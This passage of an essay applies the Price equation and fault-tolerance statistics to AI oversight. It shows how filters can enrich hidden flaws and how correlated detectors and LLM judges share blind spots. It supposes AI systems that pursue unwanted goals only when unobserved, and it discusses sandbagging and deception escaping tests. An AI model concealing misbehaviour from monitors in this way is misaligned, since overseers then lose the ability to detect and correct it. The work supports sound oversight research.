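Let w be a candidate's pass rate and z any trait we can put a number on, such as its true quality or its number of bugs. Write E for an average over the pool. Before the filter, the mean of the trait is E[z]. Afterwards each candidate counts in proportion to its pass rate, so in a large pool the survivors' mean is E[zw]/E[w]. The difference is

change in the mean of z = (E[zw] − E[z]E[w]) / E[w] = Cov(z, w) / E[w].

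A filter therefore raises the mean of any trait that covaries positively with the pass rate and lowers the mean of any trait that covaries negatively with it. Because the covariance is divided by the mean pass rate, the same covariance has a larger effect when the filter is strict.

For a yes-or-no trait, z is 1 for candidates that have it and 0 for the rest, so the mean of z is their share of the pool. In the opening example of 1,000 patches, 10% had hidden flaws, and those patches passed 90% of the time, compared with 77.5% for all patches. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.775, or 0.0125, and dividing it by 0.775 gives 0.016. So patches with hidden flaws go from 10% of the pool to 11.6% of the survivors, which matches the 90 out of 775 in the original table.

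The formula comes from evolutionary biology, where selection can happen through death. George Price derived it around 1970, and *The 'algebra of evolution'* (Hajduk, Walling and colleagues, 2020) credits the animal-breeding researcher Alan Robertson with an equivalent result at about the same time. Biologists call it the Robertson–Price identity. It is the first term of the longer Price equation, whose second term covers changes in the individuals. Here the second term is zero, because an overseer who only reads patches doesn't change them.

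Some critics dismiss the Price equation as a tautology that people mistake for a model. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, agrees that it is only a mathematical equivalence, but argues that restating a quantity can reveal relationships that were hard to see before. The critics' warning also applies to filters, because we can't derive from the equation how often a detector misses a given flaw. We can only derive what follows once we know that rate.

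It also doesn't require the filter to respond to the trait. Hajduk and colleagues applied it to 26 breeding seasons of data on superb fairy-wrens, an Australian bird. About 40% of the young died in the four weeks after leaving the nest, and heavier nestlings were more likely to survive. But the study found no evidence that nestlings with genes for greater weight survived more often, as they should have if weight itself protected them. Weight and survival rose and fell together within and between years, which suggests that changing conditions affected both. A filter can likewise reduce hidden flaws if they tend to occur in candidates that also have visible ones.

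Taking the pass rate itself as the trait gives a result about repeated checks:

change in the mean pass rate = Var(w) / E[w].

The survivors of one check are at least as likely to pass another of the same kind as the original pool was, because the variance in the candidates' chances of passing can't be negative. This holds whether or not the survivors are any better. A pass rate that rises from one round of testing to the next, when the candidates haven't been changed, shows only that some candidates were more likely to pass than others.

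### When hidden flaws gain share

For any type of candidate, the identity simplifies to

new share = old share × (pass rate of that type / mean pass rate).

So candidates with hidden flaws become a larger share of the pool exactly when they pass more often than average. This rise, called enrichment, happens easily because the visibly flawed candidates mostly fail and lower the average. The overseer rejects only 10% of the patches with hidden flaws, and she would have to reject about 24% to stop their share from rising.

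Gaining on sound candidates is harder. The number of candidates with hidden flaws per sound candidate changes by a factor of

pass rate with a hidden flaw / pass rate of sound candidates.

This exceeds 1 only if the detector flags candidates with hidden flaws less often than sound ones. The overseer rejects 10% of patches with hidden flaws and 5% of sound patches, so her review slightly reduces the number of patches with hidden flaws per 100 sound patches, from 14.3 to 13.5.

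This factor is the inverse of the likelihood ratio for that type of flaw. A flaw is in the detector's blind spot if this ratio is 1 or less, meaning the detector flags candidates with the flaw no more often than sound ones. Passing the check is then no evidence against the flaw, and may be evidence for it.

### Repeating the check

Suppose half the candidates in a pool are sound, 45% have a visible flaw and 5% have a hidden one. Each check flags 5% of the sound candidates, 90% of those with visible flaws and 10% of those with hidden flaws, and the overseer discards every flagged candidate. A candidate's chance of passing each check depends only on its type, not on earlier results.

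| Checks passed | Sound | Visible flaw | Hidden flaw | Hidden share of flawed candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 10% |
| 1 | 84% | 8% | 8% | 50% |
| 2 | 91% | 1% | 8% | 90% |
| 3 | 92% | 0.1% | 8% | 99% |
| 10 | 94% | 0% | 6% | 100% |
| 20 | 97% | 0% | 3% | 100% |

The pool improves with every check, but a growing share of the remaining flaws are hidden. Candidates with hidden flaws are nine times as likely to pass as those with visible flaws, so each check multiplies the ratio of hidden to visible flaws by nine. The ratio starts at 1 to 9, rises to 1 to 1 after one check, and reaches 9 to 1 after two.

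The share of survivors with hidden flaws peaks at 8.2% after the second check. The mean pass rate is 56.5% on the first check, 87.8% on the second and 93.8% on the third. The third rate exceeds the 90% pass rate of candidates with hidden flaws, so their share starts to fall. It falls slowly, dropping back below the original 5% only after 12 checks, by which time the overseer has also discarded 46% of the sound candidates.

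The long-run result depends on which type passes most often. The next table shows hidden flaws as a share of all survivors at three flag rates, with everything else unchanged.

| Checks passed | Flag rate of 10% | Flag rate of 5% | Flag rate of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 8.0% | 8.4% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 8.2% | 9.0% | 9.9% |
| 3 | 7.8% | 9.1% | 10.4% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 9.1% | 14.3% |
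| 20 | 3.3% | 9.1% | 21.8% |

The detector flags items with hidden flaws 5% of the time, the same rate at which it flags sound items. Once the visible flaws are gone, further checks discard the same proportion of each, so hidden flaws stay at one in eleven.

At a flag rate of 0, the share of sound candidates rises to 89.5% after three checks. It then falls, because the only candidates left to discard are sound ones that set off false alarms. The share is down to 78% after 20 checks, and after 45, hidden flaws slightly outnumber sound candidates.

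A detector can flag flawed candidates less often than sound ones if the flaw makes a candidate look better, as when reward models give higher scores to longer answers that are wrong. This can also happen if the detector tends to flag unusual candidates, including sound ones, as the exact-match grader did with paraphrases. A program written to pass a particular test could avoid such rejections by sticking closely to the expected form.

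This kind of enrichment requires false alarms, because if the detector never flagged a sound candidate, no flawed candidate could pass more often than a sound one. An overseer could limit the enrichment by reviewing flagged candidates a second time and reinstating the sound ones. If she reinstated all the sound ones, hidden flaws with a flag rate of 0 would level off at 9.1% instead of rising.

All these figures depend on the checks being independent. Running the same automatic test 20 times would usually have the same effect as running it once, and even different checks may miss the same flaws, a problem the next section covers.

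#### When hidden flaws are more harmful

A count of flawed candidates treats every flaw as equally bad. Suppose instead that a visible flaw does 1 unit of harm and a hidden one does 20, perhaps because users discover it only after relying on the product. With the original flag rates, the first check lowers the share of flawed candidates from 50% to 16% but raises the average harm per candidate from 1.45 units to 1.67.

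Applying the identity with harm as the trait shows that the first check raises the average harm if a hidden flaw is more than about 12.5 times as harmful as a visible one. Total harm still falls, from 145 to about 95 units per 100 original candidates, because fewer candidates remain. The average matters more to someone who will keep checking until a fixed number of candidates have passed.

### Candidates with many flaws

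An AI model can misbehave in many ways at once, so a single label of "visible" or "hidden" doesn't describe it well. Suppose candidates have an average of 9 visible flaws and 1 hidden flaw, and the overseer keeps only those with no visible flaws. The number of hidden flaws in the survivors depends on how the two kinds occur together. The numbers in the three cases below are illustrative.

#### A shared cause

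In the first case, some candidates are more prone to flaws of every kind. Each candidate has a flaw rate λ, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 10, and its number of flaws follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ. Each flaw has a 0.9 probability of being visible, so a candidate with rate λ has an average of 0.9λ visible flaws and 0.1λ hidden ones.

The probability that it has no visible flaws is e^(−0.9λ). The density of λ in the pool is proportional to e^(−λ/10), so among the survivors it is proportional to

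e^(−λ/10) × e^(−0.9λ) = e^(−λ).

This is an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The filter has cut the average flaw rate from 10 to 1, so the survivors average 0.1 hidden flaws. About 91% of them have none, compared with half of the original pool.

An AI system might fit this case if its misbehaviour came mostly from one source, such as poor training data or a general disregard for instructions. Good behaviour on the tests would then be strong evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, even though the tests don't measure the hidden flaws.

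#### Independent flaws

If the numbers of visible and hidden flaws are independent, a candidate's lack of visible flaws gives no information about its hidden ones. The survivors therefore average 1 hidden flaw, the same as the pool.

For example, a model's tendency to insult users might be unrelated to its tendency to make subtle errors in chemistry. Selecting for politeness would then produce a polite model that made just as many chemistry errors. Reducing those errors would require selecting with a test that detects them.

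#### A fixed total

Finally, suppose every candidate has exactly 10 flaws, and candidates differ only in how many are visible. Any candidate with no visible flaws must then have 10 hidden ones, so the filter has made hidden flaws ten times as common among the survivors.

This could describe a set of AI systems that all have the same unwanted goal, where some pursue it openly and others pursue it only when nobody is likely to notice. Rejecting the systems that pursue it openly would leave the ones that conceal it, so a clean test record would be a bad sign because it would suggest concealment.

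If each of the 10 flaws were independently visible with probability 0.9, only one candidate in 10 billion would have no visible flaws. The fixed total matters in practice when something hides all of a candidate's flaws together. If 90% of candidates have 10 visible flaws and the other 10% have 10 hidden ones, the averages are still 9 visible and 1 hidden, but one candidate in ten passes.

#### Telling the cases apart

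The shared-cause filter also passes exactly one candidate in ten, and so does the independent filter if visible flaws have the same distribution in both cases. An overseer therefore cannot use the pass rate or the average number of flaws of each kind to tell which case she faces.

| Case | Covariance of hidden flaws and passing | Average hidden flaws in survivors | Change in expected hidden flaws per visible flaw |
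|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | −0.09 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| Independent | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed total | +0.9 | 10 | −1 |

Dividing each covariance by the pass rate of 0.1 gives the change from the pool's average of 1, as the identity requires.

If someone later discovers the hidden flaws, comparing each candidate's visible and hidden counts with the last column shows which case is closest. In the shared-cause case, a candidate with k visible flaws has an average of 0.1 × (k + 1) hidden ones, so candidates with more visible flaws also have more hidden ones on average, whereas with a fixed total they have fewer.

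Real pools can also fall between the cases. If every candidate had a flaw rate of 10, the Poisson counts of visible and hidden flaws would be independent, and the survivors would average 1 hidden flaw. If the rates followed a gamma distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 3.2, the survivors would average 0.53. A clean record is evidence of fewer hidden flaws only to the extent that candidates differ in their underlying rates. A developer may therefore learn less from a clean record when choosing between two near-identical versions of a model than when comparing models from different companies.

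Repairing flaws has a different effect from discarding flawed candidates. If the overseer repaired every visible flaw and kept the whole pool, the average number of hidden flaws would stay at 1 in all three cases. In the shared-cause case, the repair record would still help predict hidden flaws. Candidates that needed 20 repairs would average 2.1 hidden flaws, compared with 0.1 for those that needed none, although both groups would now look equally clean.

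### Do defects found predict defects left?

Software engineers have collected the kind of data this comparison requires. They count the faults that testers find in each module of a program, fix them, and later count the faults that turn up in the same module.

Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić (2013), in *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems*, compared modules' fault counts before and after release for five releases of a telephone-exchange system at Ericsson. Modules with more faults before release also tended to have more afterwards, with correlations of 0.27, 0.56, 0.67, 0.70 and 0.88. For comparison, the shared-cause illustration implies a correlation of 0.67 between visible and hidden flaws. Module size doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because its correlation with total faults was never above 0.37.

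An earlier replication had also found a positive relationship between faults before and after release. It suggested that some modules are more central to the design and so remain prone to faults throughout their lives, which would be a shared cause of both. In data from Eclipse, an open-source programming tool, the correlation was above 0.9.

The original study, by Fenton and Ohlsson, seemed to show the opposite. In the two releases it examined, modules with no faults after release accounted for 93% and 77% of the faults found before release. But in the release with the 93% figure, a tenth of the modules contained all the later faults, so at least 90% of the modules had none. If earlier and later faults were unrelated, those modules would still contain about 90% of the earlier faults, which is close to 93%. The 93% figure is therefore weak evidence that modules with many faults before release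 have fewer afterwards.

Uneven testing can hide a shared cause or look like a fixed total. Suppose every module starts with 10 faults, and testers find 9 of them in the modules they test thoroughly but only 5 in the others. The modules with more faults found then have fewer left. Galinac Grbac and colleagues describe a project studied by Wu and colleagues in which the 38% of modules that had not seemed fault-prone in testing accounted for 94% of the faults in the field. The same developers' next project didn't show this pattern, and Wu and colleagues attributed the difference to how much review and testing each project received. None of the three telecommunications studies had data on testing effort.

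This is also a problem for anyone who forecasts from such counts. *Focusing Testing by Using Inspection and Product Metrics* (2014) recommends monitoring the quality of code inspections, for example by how fast the inspectors read, before relying on the number of defects they find, because a short defect list can mean either good code or a careless inspection.

Direct evidence on inspection comes from small projects. In *Guiding Testing Activities by Predicting Defect-prone Parts Using Product and Inspection Metrics* (2013), the five modules with the most inspection defects contained more than 80% of the defects that testing later found. But the top three contained only about 30%. Those three made up about a quarter of the defect-prone modules, so for them the prediction was barely better than chance. With only about a dozen modules, one or two can decide the result.

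#### Whether escaped bugs are a different kind

Even if flaws share a cause, the ones that escape may not be a random sample. *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared 7,128 bugs that surfaced after release with an equal number that developers caught earlier, all from open-source projects in C, C++ and Java. The escaped bugs were concentrated in older code that developers had changed often. In C and C++, they also took longer to fix and needed more complex changes. The researchers warn of survivorship bias in testing research, because engineers design their tools around the faults that existing tools already catch.

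The shared-cause illustration assumes every flaw is equally likely to be visible, but these results suggest that the likelihood varies with the code. If faults are harder to detect in some modules than in others, a clean record partly reflects that difficulty, which moves the pool towards the fixed-total case.

The study's classification of bugs is uncertain. A program sorted them using labels, the wording of reports and whether the reporter belonged to the project. A manual check of 400 cases found 12 errors, or 3%. But only about 4% of the 193,000 bugs counted as escaped, so if the 400 cases had a similar mix, many of those could be misclassified even with an overall error rate of 3%.

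A much smaller project found less difference between the defects inspectors catch and those they miss. In *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013), testing after inspection found seven functional defects, most of them of the two types that the inspectors had already found most often. Seven defects are too few to weigh against the larger study, and missing some defects of a familiar type is different from missing the whole type.

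On balance, the module studies favour a shared cause for ordinary programming mistakes, but they count only the faults that someone eventually found. Those faults were also accidents, whereas an AI system could have an aim that benefits from escaping the tests.

### Do different kinds of misbehaviour occur together in language models?

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 language models from nine developers on 37 kinds of behaviour, including honesty, privacy protection and acceptance of correction. They used 904 scenarios that put the models under pressure, such as conflicting instructions or a user who keeps pushing. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each response from 1 to 5. On a sample of 50 scenarios, its scores correlated at 0.84 with the average human rating.

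Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on the others. Correlations between pairs of behaviours were positive in 95.3% of cases and averaged 0.54. If the relationships are roughly linear, a model that scores one standard deviation above average on one behaviour will score about half a standard deviation above average on another.

Petrova and Burden also looked for a single underlying factor, as psychologists do with intelligence tests. One factor accounted for 60.2% of the variation in scores, and the next for only 7.8%. They in effect propose a shared cause, suggesting that training a model to improve one behaviour might improve others, and that its general score might predict behaviour nobody has tested.

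Part of that cause may be general capability. Among the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of overall capability, the score had a correlation of 0.72 with the general factor, so capability could account for about half of the factor's variation. That part of the association would be absent if a developer were choosing among equally capable versions of one model, and a good result on one behaviour would then be weaker evidence about the others.

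The association may also reflect how developers work. A company that invests heavily in safety training probably trains against many kinds of misbehaviour. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that this could produce the same correlations without any common disposition inside the models. If so, the correlations might not extend to flaws that developers don't know to train against. Petrova and Burden also note that 24 models are few for an analysis of 37 behaviours.

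The paper singles out self-preservation as the exception because it was the only behaviour with a negative relationship to the general factor. The relationship was very weak, at −0.11, and with 24 models it could easily be zero. Its direction is also hard to interpret. A 5 on the paper's scale always means exemplary conduct, so a negative value should mean that generally better models handled self-preservation slightly worse. But the paper describes better models as showing less self-preservation, which would fit the general pattern. The safest reading is that self-preservation was roughly independent of the other behaviours in this sample.

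For the three cases, the main difficulty is that every behaviour in the study was visible to its tests. The correlations show that visible flaws occur together, but the filter model depends on whether visible flaws occur with hidden ones. A model that misbehaved only when it was confident that nobody was testing it would have scored well on all 37 behaviours.

The behaviours that most resemble hidden flaws were also hard to measure. Sandbagging, where a model hides what it can do, had the weakest positive relationship with the general factor, at 0.23. But the models averaged 4.83 out of 5 on it, which leaves little variation to correlate with the general factor. Near-perfect scores could mean that the models don't sandbag or that the scenarios fail to reveal it.

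Experiments that deliberately create misbehaviour provide another kind of evidence. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave more widely, a result known as emergent misalignment. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models trained on misaligned code or trivia answers differed from the original model on several dimensions, including harmfulness, unhelpfulness and dishonesty. A single cause can therefore affect many traits together. These experiments don't show that such causes explain most of the differences between the models a developer would ordinarily choose from.

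A closer parallel to the software studies would compare models' pre-release test records with the flaws that users and researchers find after release. It would have to account for how hard people looked at each model, since popular models get more scrutiny and would appear to have more hidden flaws for that reason alone.

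## Several detectors with shared blind spots

Two detectors that each miss 10% of flaws will together miss 1% only if the flaws that escape the first are as likely as any others to escape the second. The repeated checks in the previous section didn't meet this condition, because hidden flaws were more likely than visible ones to pass every check. Software engineers have worked out how many more flaws get through when detectors share blind spots, and under what conditions two detectors can together miss less than 1%.

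### Two detectors of the same kind

For critical systems such as flight control, engineers sometimes have separate teams write programs to one specification and let the programs vote on each output, hoping that they will fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why independent failure is unlikely even if the teams never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails, the input was probably a hard one and the other programs are more likely to fail on it too.

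They compare this to tossing two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same reasoning to finding faults. Let m be a flaw's miss rate, the probability that a randomly chosen detector of a given kind misses it. Suppose two such detectors work separately, so that for any particular flaw, a miss by one doesn't change the other's chance of missing it. Both then miss that flaw with probability m². Averaging over all flaws gives

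share that both miss = E[m²] = (E[m])² + Var(m).

The first term is the result if the detectors miss flaws independently. The variance can't be negative, so a second detector of the same kind leaves at least as many flaws as it would under independence. The two results are equal only if every flaw is equally hard to find.

Suppose 90% of the flaws in a pool of patches are ordinary ones, which human readers miss 2% of the time. The other 10% cause failures only on rare inputs, such as February 29, and readers miss them 82% of the time. The average miss rate is 10%. Two readers both miss

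0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 0.068,

or 6.8% of the flaws, and nearly all of these are rare-input flaws. The second reader misses 68% of the flaws that got past the first. It would take 12 readers to bring the remainder below 1%.

A classifier that always gives the same verdict on the same patch is the extreme case. Each flaw's miss rate is then either 0 or 1. If the average miss rate is 10%, the variance is 0.09, and 10% of the flaws remain undetected after a second run.

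### Detectors of different kinds

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, so that an input that is hard for one team may be easy for another. For two kinds of detector, A and B, the formula becomes

share that both miss = E[m_A × m_B] = E[m_A] × E[m_B] + Cov(m_A, m_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, and the pair then leaves fewer flaws than independence predicts.

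Suppose the overseer adds a fuzzer, a program that runs each patch on many random and unusual inputs. It misses 2% of the rare-input flaws and 10.9% of the ordinary ones, so its average miss rate is also 10%.

| Checks | Flaws left | Share of these that are rare-input flaws |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 10% | 82% |
| One fuzzer run | 10% | 2% |
| Two readers | 6.8% | 99% |
| Two fuzzer runs | 1.1% | 0.4% |
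| One reader and one fuzzer run | 0.4% | 46% |

It would take 17 readers to leave as few flaws as one reader and one fuzzer run. If each reader also rejected 5% of the sound patches at random, 17 readers would discard 58% of them. Readers can't detect the rare-input flaws but the fuzzer can, so whether a flaw counts as hidden depends on the detector.

The difference matters more if the flaws that readers miss are the most harmful. Littlewood and colleagues show that the same formulas hold when each fault is weighted by the failures it causes. If a rare-input flaw does 20 times as much harm as an ordinary one, two readers leave 46% of the harm in place, while a reader and a fuzzer leave about 1%.

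A second detector can be useful even if it is poor on its own. A second reader catches only 32% of the flaws that the first reader missed. A detector that caught 40% of every kind of flaw would be a better second check, even though it would miss six times as many flaws overall as a reader does.

But a mixed pair can leave more flaws than the better of the two same-kind pairs. If the fuzzer missed 5% of all flaws regardless of kind, a reader and a fuzzer would leave 0.5%, and two fuzzer runs would leave 0.25%. A mixed pair can never leave more flaws than the worse same-kind pair, because E[m_A × m_B] is at most the geometric mean of E[m_A²] and E[m_B²].

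### What happened when people wrote or checked programs

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, review an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson ran 27 such programs on a million test cases, and the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Groups of three that decided by majority vote were still about ten times as reliable, on average, as single programs, though some groups were less reliable than the best single programs.

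Littlewood and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment with two simulated railway-signalling programs, each containing eight planted faults. The final data covered 27 students who checked the code by reading it and 36 who tested it by running it. How hard a fault was to find depended heavily on the method. One fault escaped 15% of the checkers but 94% of the testers, and another escaped 81% of the checkers but 28% of the testers.

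| Share of faults left | Two checkers | Two testers | One of each | One of each, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 23.5% | 28.2% | 19.9% | 19.4% |
| Program 2 | 25.3% | 32.9% | 17.9% | 21.7% |

A checker paired with a tester left the fewest faults in both programs, although the covariance in Program 1 was slightly positive. So a mixed pair can be the best choice even if it does no better than independence would predict.

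The negative covariance in Program 2 is less certain. It corresponds to a correlation of about −0.5 across only eight faults, which could easily arise by chance. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues said that nobody could then justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system.

### Votes and averages

The examples so far reject a patch if any detector flags it. To limit false alarms, an overseer might use a majority vote instead, but voting does little about a shared blind spot. Three readers voting miss 9.3% of the flaws, compared with 10% for one reader and 2.8% for three readers whose misses are independent. Five readers miss 9.6%. Each reader misses a rare-input flaw more often than not, so a larger panel is more likely to outvote the few who notice it. As the panel grows, it approaches catching every ordinary flaw and missing every rare-input one.

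Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern for programs that vote. In one of their hypothetical examples, the system was most reliable with seven programs, and adding more made it less reliable. In another, it took 17 programs to bring the probability of failure below one in a billion, whereas five would have been enough if the programs had failed independently.

Detectors that give scores can be averaged. Majka and El-Mhamdi propose combining several measures as a possible defence against Goodhart's law but leave the analysis to future work. In the normal model, the benefit depends on ρ, used here for the correlation between two detectors' errors on the same candidate. If each of k detectors has an error variance of e², the average of their scores has an error variance of

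e² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

The overseer picks the highest-scoring of 100 patches. Their quality has a standard deviation of 1, her independent errors have a standard deviation of 2, and her pick has an average quality of 1.12. Averaging her scores with those of three equally accurate colleagues raises this to 1.77 if the four sets of errors are uncorrelated, but only to 1.34 if the correlation between them, ρ, is 0.5. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of such colleagues would raise it only to 1.45, the same as two detectors with uncorrelated errors. In general, an unlimited panel performs as well as 1/ρ detectors with uncorrelated errors.

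### How similar are the errors of AI models?

Developers often check one language model with another, or with a panel of models, hoping that different models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

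| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Using models from different companies made only a small difference. After accounting for accuracy and other features, two models from the same company agreed on their errors more often than models from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. Accuracy mattered more. On Helm, the fitted model implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time when both were wrong.

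The comparison with random answers makes the overlap look more surprising than it is, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If models that err choose among three wrong options with probabilities of 75%, 15% and 10%, two of them will agree about 60% of the time even if they have nothing else in common. This is Eckhardt and Lee's point about difficulty again, but the overlap still weakens the second check.

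Mistakes in the answer key could partly explain why more accurate models appear to share more of their errors. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as making the same error. These questions make up a larger share of accurate models' apparent errors because those models make fewer real ones.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and compared the ratings with human ones. The errors of two models with average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. By the formula for averages, averaging any number of such models would reduce error no more than averaging about one and a half models with uncorrelated errors. The true correlation may be lower, since any mistake in the human rating affects both models' measured errors.

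#### A measure that adjusts for accuracy

Agreement on wrong answers doesn't show how often two models are wrong together. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that covers both, called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement):

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer, right or wrong, if each chooses according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their wrong answers evenly. For two models that are each 70% accurate on ten-option questions, expected agreement is 0.7² + 0.3²/9, or 0.50. If their observed agreement is 0.65, CAPA is (0.65 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.30. A CAPA of zero means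 the models agree no more often than expected by chance.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and harder questions didn't seem to explain much of it. Goel and colleagues also suggest that switching architectures may not be enough to make the mistakes more varied.

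Both studies predate the strongest models of 2026, and both compare models of differing ability instead of following the same models as they improve. They give a reason to expect more overlap among newer models but don't measure it.

### When the judge resembles the model it judges

A judge that shares a model's mistakes will accept some of its wrong answers as correct. Kim and colleagues simulated this by treating one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Suppose the judge is wrong on a share j of the questions, both models are wrong on a share b, and a is the fraction of their joint errors on which they give the same answer. Then

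inflation of the model's accuracy = a × b − (j − b).

The first part counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts right answers that the judge rejects because its own answer is wrong.

For example, suppose the judge is wrong on 20% of questions and a weaker model on 40%, with 15% in common. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of these shared errors, the judge wrongly accepts 9% of the model's answers. It also wrongly rejects the 5% where only the judge is wrong, so the model's accuracy looks 4 percentage points too high. If they agreed on only a third of the shared errors, the wrong acceptances and rejections would cancel. At 60% agreement, a stronger model that is wrong on 10% of questions, including 8% that the judge also gets wrong, would look about 7 points less accurate than it is. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in their data, with judges overrating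 models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrating more accurate ones.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. They measured similarity separately, on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice versions, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

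Across all pairs, the score a judge gave a model correlated with the judge's similarity to that model at 0.84 on average. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble capable judges. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Goel and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish that similarity causes the higher scores, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar without also changing its abilities.

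If it does, a judge's miss rate on a standard set of flaws can be a poor estimate of its miss rate on a particular model's flaws. Suppose an AI judge has the same miss rates as the human readers, and the patches come from a model with similar weaknesses, so that half of the flaws, rather than a tenth, are rare-input flaws. The judge then misses 42% of the flaws instead of 10%, and two such judges both miss 34%. One judge and one fuzzer run would still both miss only about 0.9%.

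#### Rare flaws barely affect the correlation

The exam questions in these studies test for common factual and reasoning errors. A flaw that appears in one answer in 10,000 would appear about once in either leaderboard. The questions also don't test whether two judges would both miss deliberate deception or a hidden backdoor.

Two detectors can have almost uncorrelated misses and still share a serious blind spot. Suppose every detector misses the same 0.1% of flaws, and independently has a 10% chance of missing each of the others. The correlation between two detectors' misses is then less than 0.01, and together they miss 1.1% of flaws, close to the 1.0% expected if their misses were fully independent. But after five such checks, 99% of the remaining flaws are undetectable by any detector of this kind.

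### Estimating the overlap when some flaws are never found

Calculating the covariance requires the number of flaws that both detectors missed, but the record doesn't include those flaws. Suppose the patches contain 1,000 flaws and two readers have the miss rates above. On average, both readers find 868 flaws, each finds another 32 alone, and both miss 68.

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. Here, one reader found 900 flaws, and the other found 868 of those, or 96.4%. The method assumes that the second reader also found 96.4% of all flaws, which gives a total of about 934 and leaves only one flaw to find, when there are actually 68. With one reader and one fuzzer run, the method overestimates the number of remaining flaws, giving 12 when there are about 4.

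These errors arise because the method assumes that the covariance is zero, which we can't test from the counts. The same counts fit a correlation between the readers' misses of −0.04, if no flaws escaped both readers, or 0.64, if 68 did. Calculating the correlation from the discovered flaws alone always gives a negative value, because every flaw on the list was caught by at least one reader. Anyone who does this will wrongly conclude that the readers complement each other.

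More readers give more information. If five readers check the same patches separately, on average about 41 flaws will be found by exactly one of them and 18 by exactly two. If every flaw had a miss rate of 10%, fewer than one flaw would be found by only one reader. We can therefore infer that some flaws are hard to find, and the ratio of 41 to 18 implies that their miss rate is about 82%. This gives a correct estimate that about 37 flaws escaped all five readers. But the counts would be exactly the same if the patches also contained 50 flaws that readers never notice.

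#### Planted flaws

An experimenter who plants known flaws can count the ones that both detectors miss. The experimenter can also estimate miss rates for broad classes of flaw. In the railway data, checkers missed 70% of the faults that involved a particular rule for labelling train routes and 33% of the others, while testers missed 29% and 55% respectively. From these four rates alone, Littlewood and colleagues calculated that a checker and a tester would both miss 18.8% of the faults across both programs, almost the same as the 18.9% from the fault-by-fault data.

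For two checkers, the class rates gave 20.7% instead of 24.4% because they don't reflect differences in difficulty within each class. The close match for the mixed pair was measured on the same data that supplied the rates, so it doesn't show that the method would work as well on new programs.

If it does, someone could apply the rates to a pool with a different mix of flaws. With equal numbers of the two classes, a checker and a tester would leave 19.4% of the flaws, and two testers would leave 19.2%. The better pair depends on the mix of flaws in the pool, even when the detectors stay the same.

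People can only plant flaws that somebody has thought of. The railway faults came from real projects where engineers had already found them, so they could not include a fault that every existing method misses.

#### Checking a sample of the survivors

The overseer can also take a random sample of the candidates that passed both detectors and examine them with a slower, more thorough method. This directly estimates how many flaws both detectors missed, among the kinds the thorough method can find. The sample has to be large if flaws are rare. According to a calculation in the 2001 review, the overseer would have to examine about 4,600 survivors and find no flaws to be 99% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is flawed.

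An estimate of the overlap can also go out of date. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* studies how debugging can make separately written programs more reliable but also more alike. The same could happen to detectors if developers use one list of known flaws to improve them all. Training a model against some of the detectors can also change the overlap, because it can change which flaws the model produces. This is one reason to keep a detector out of training.

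## When training changes the candidates

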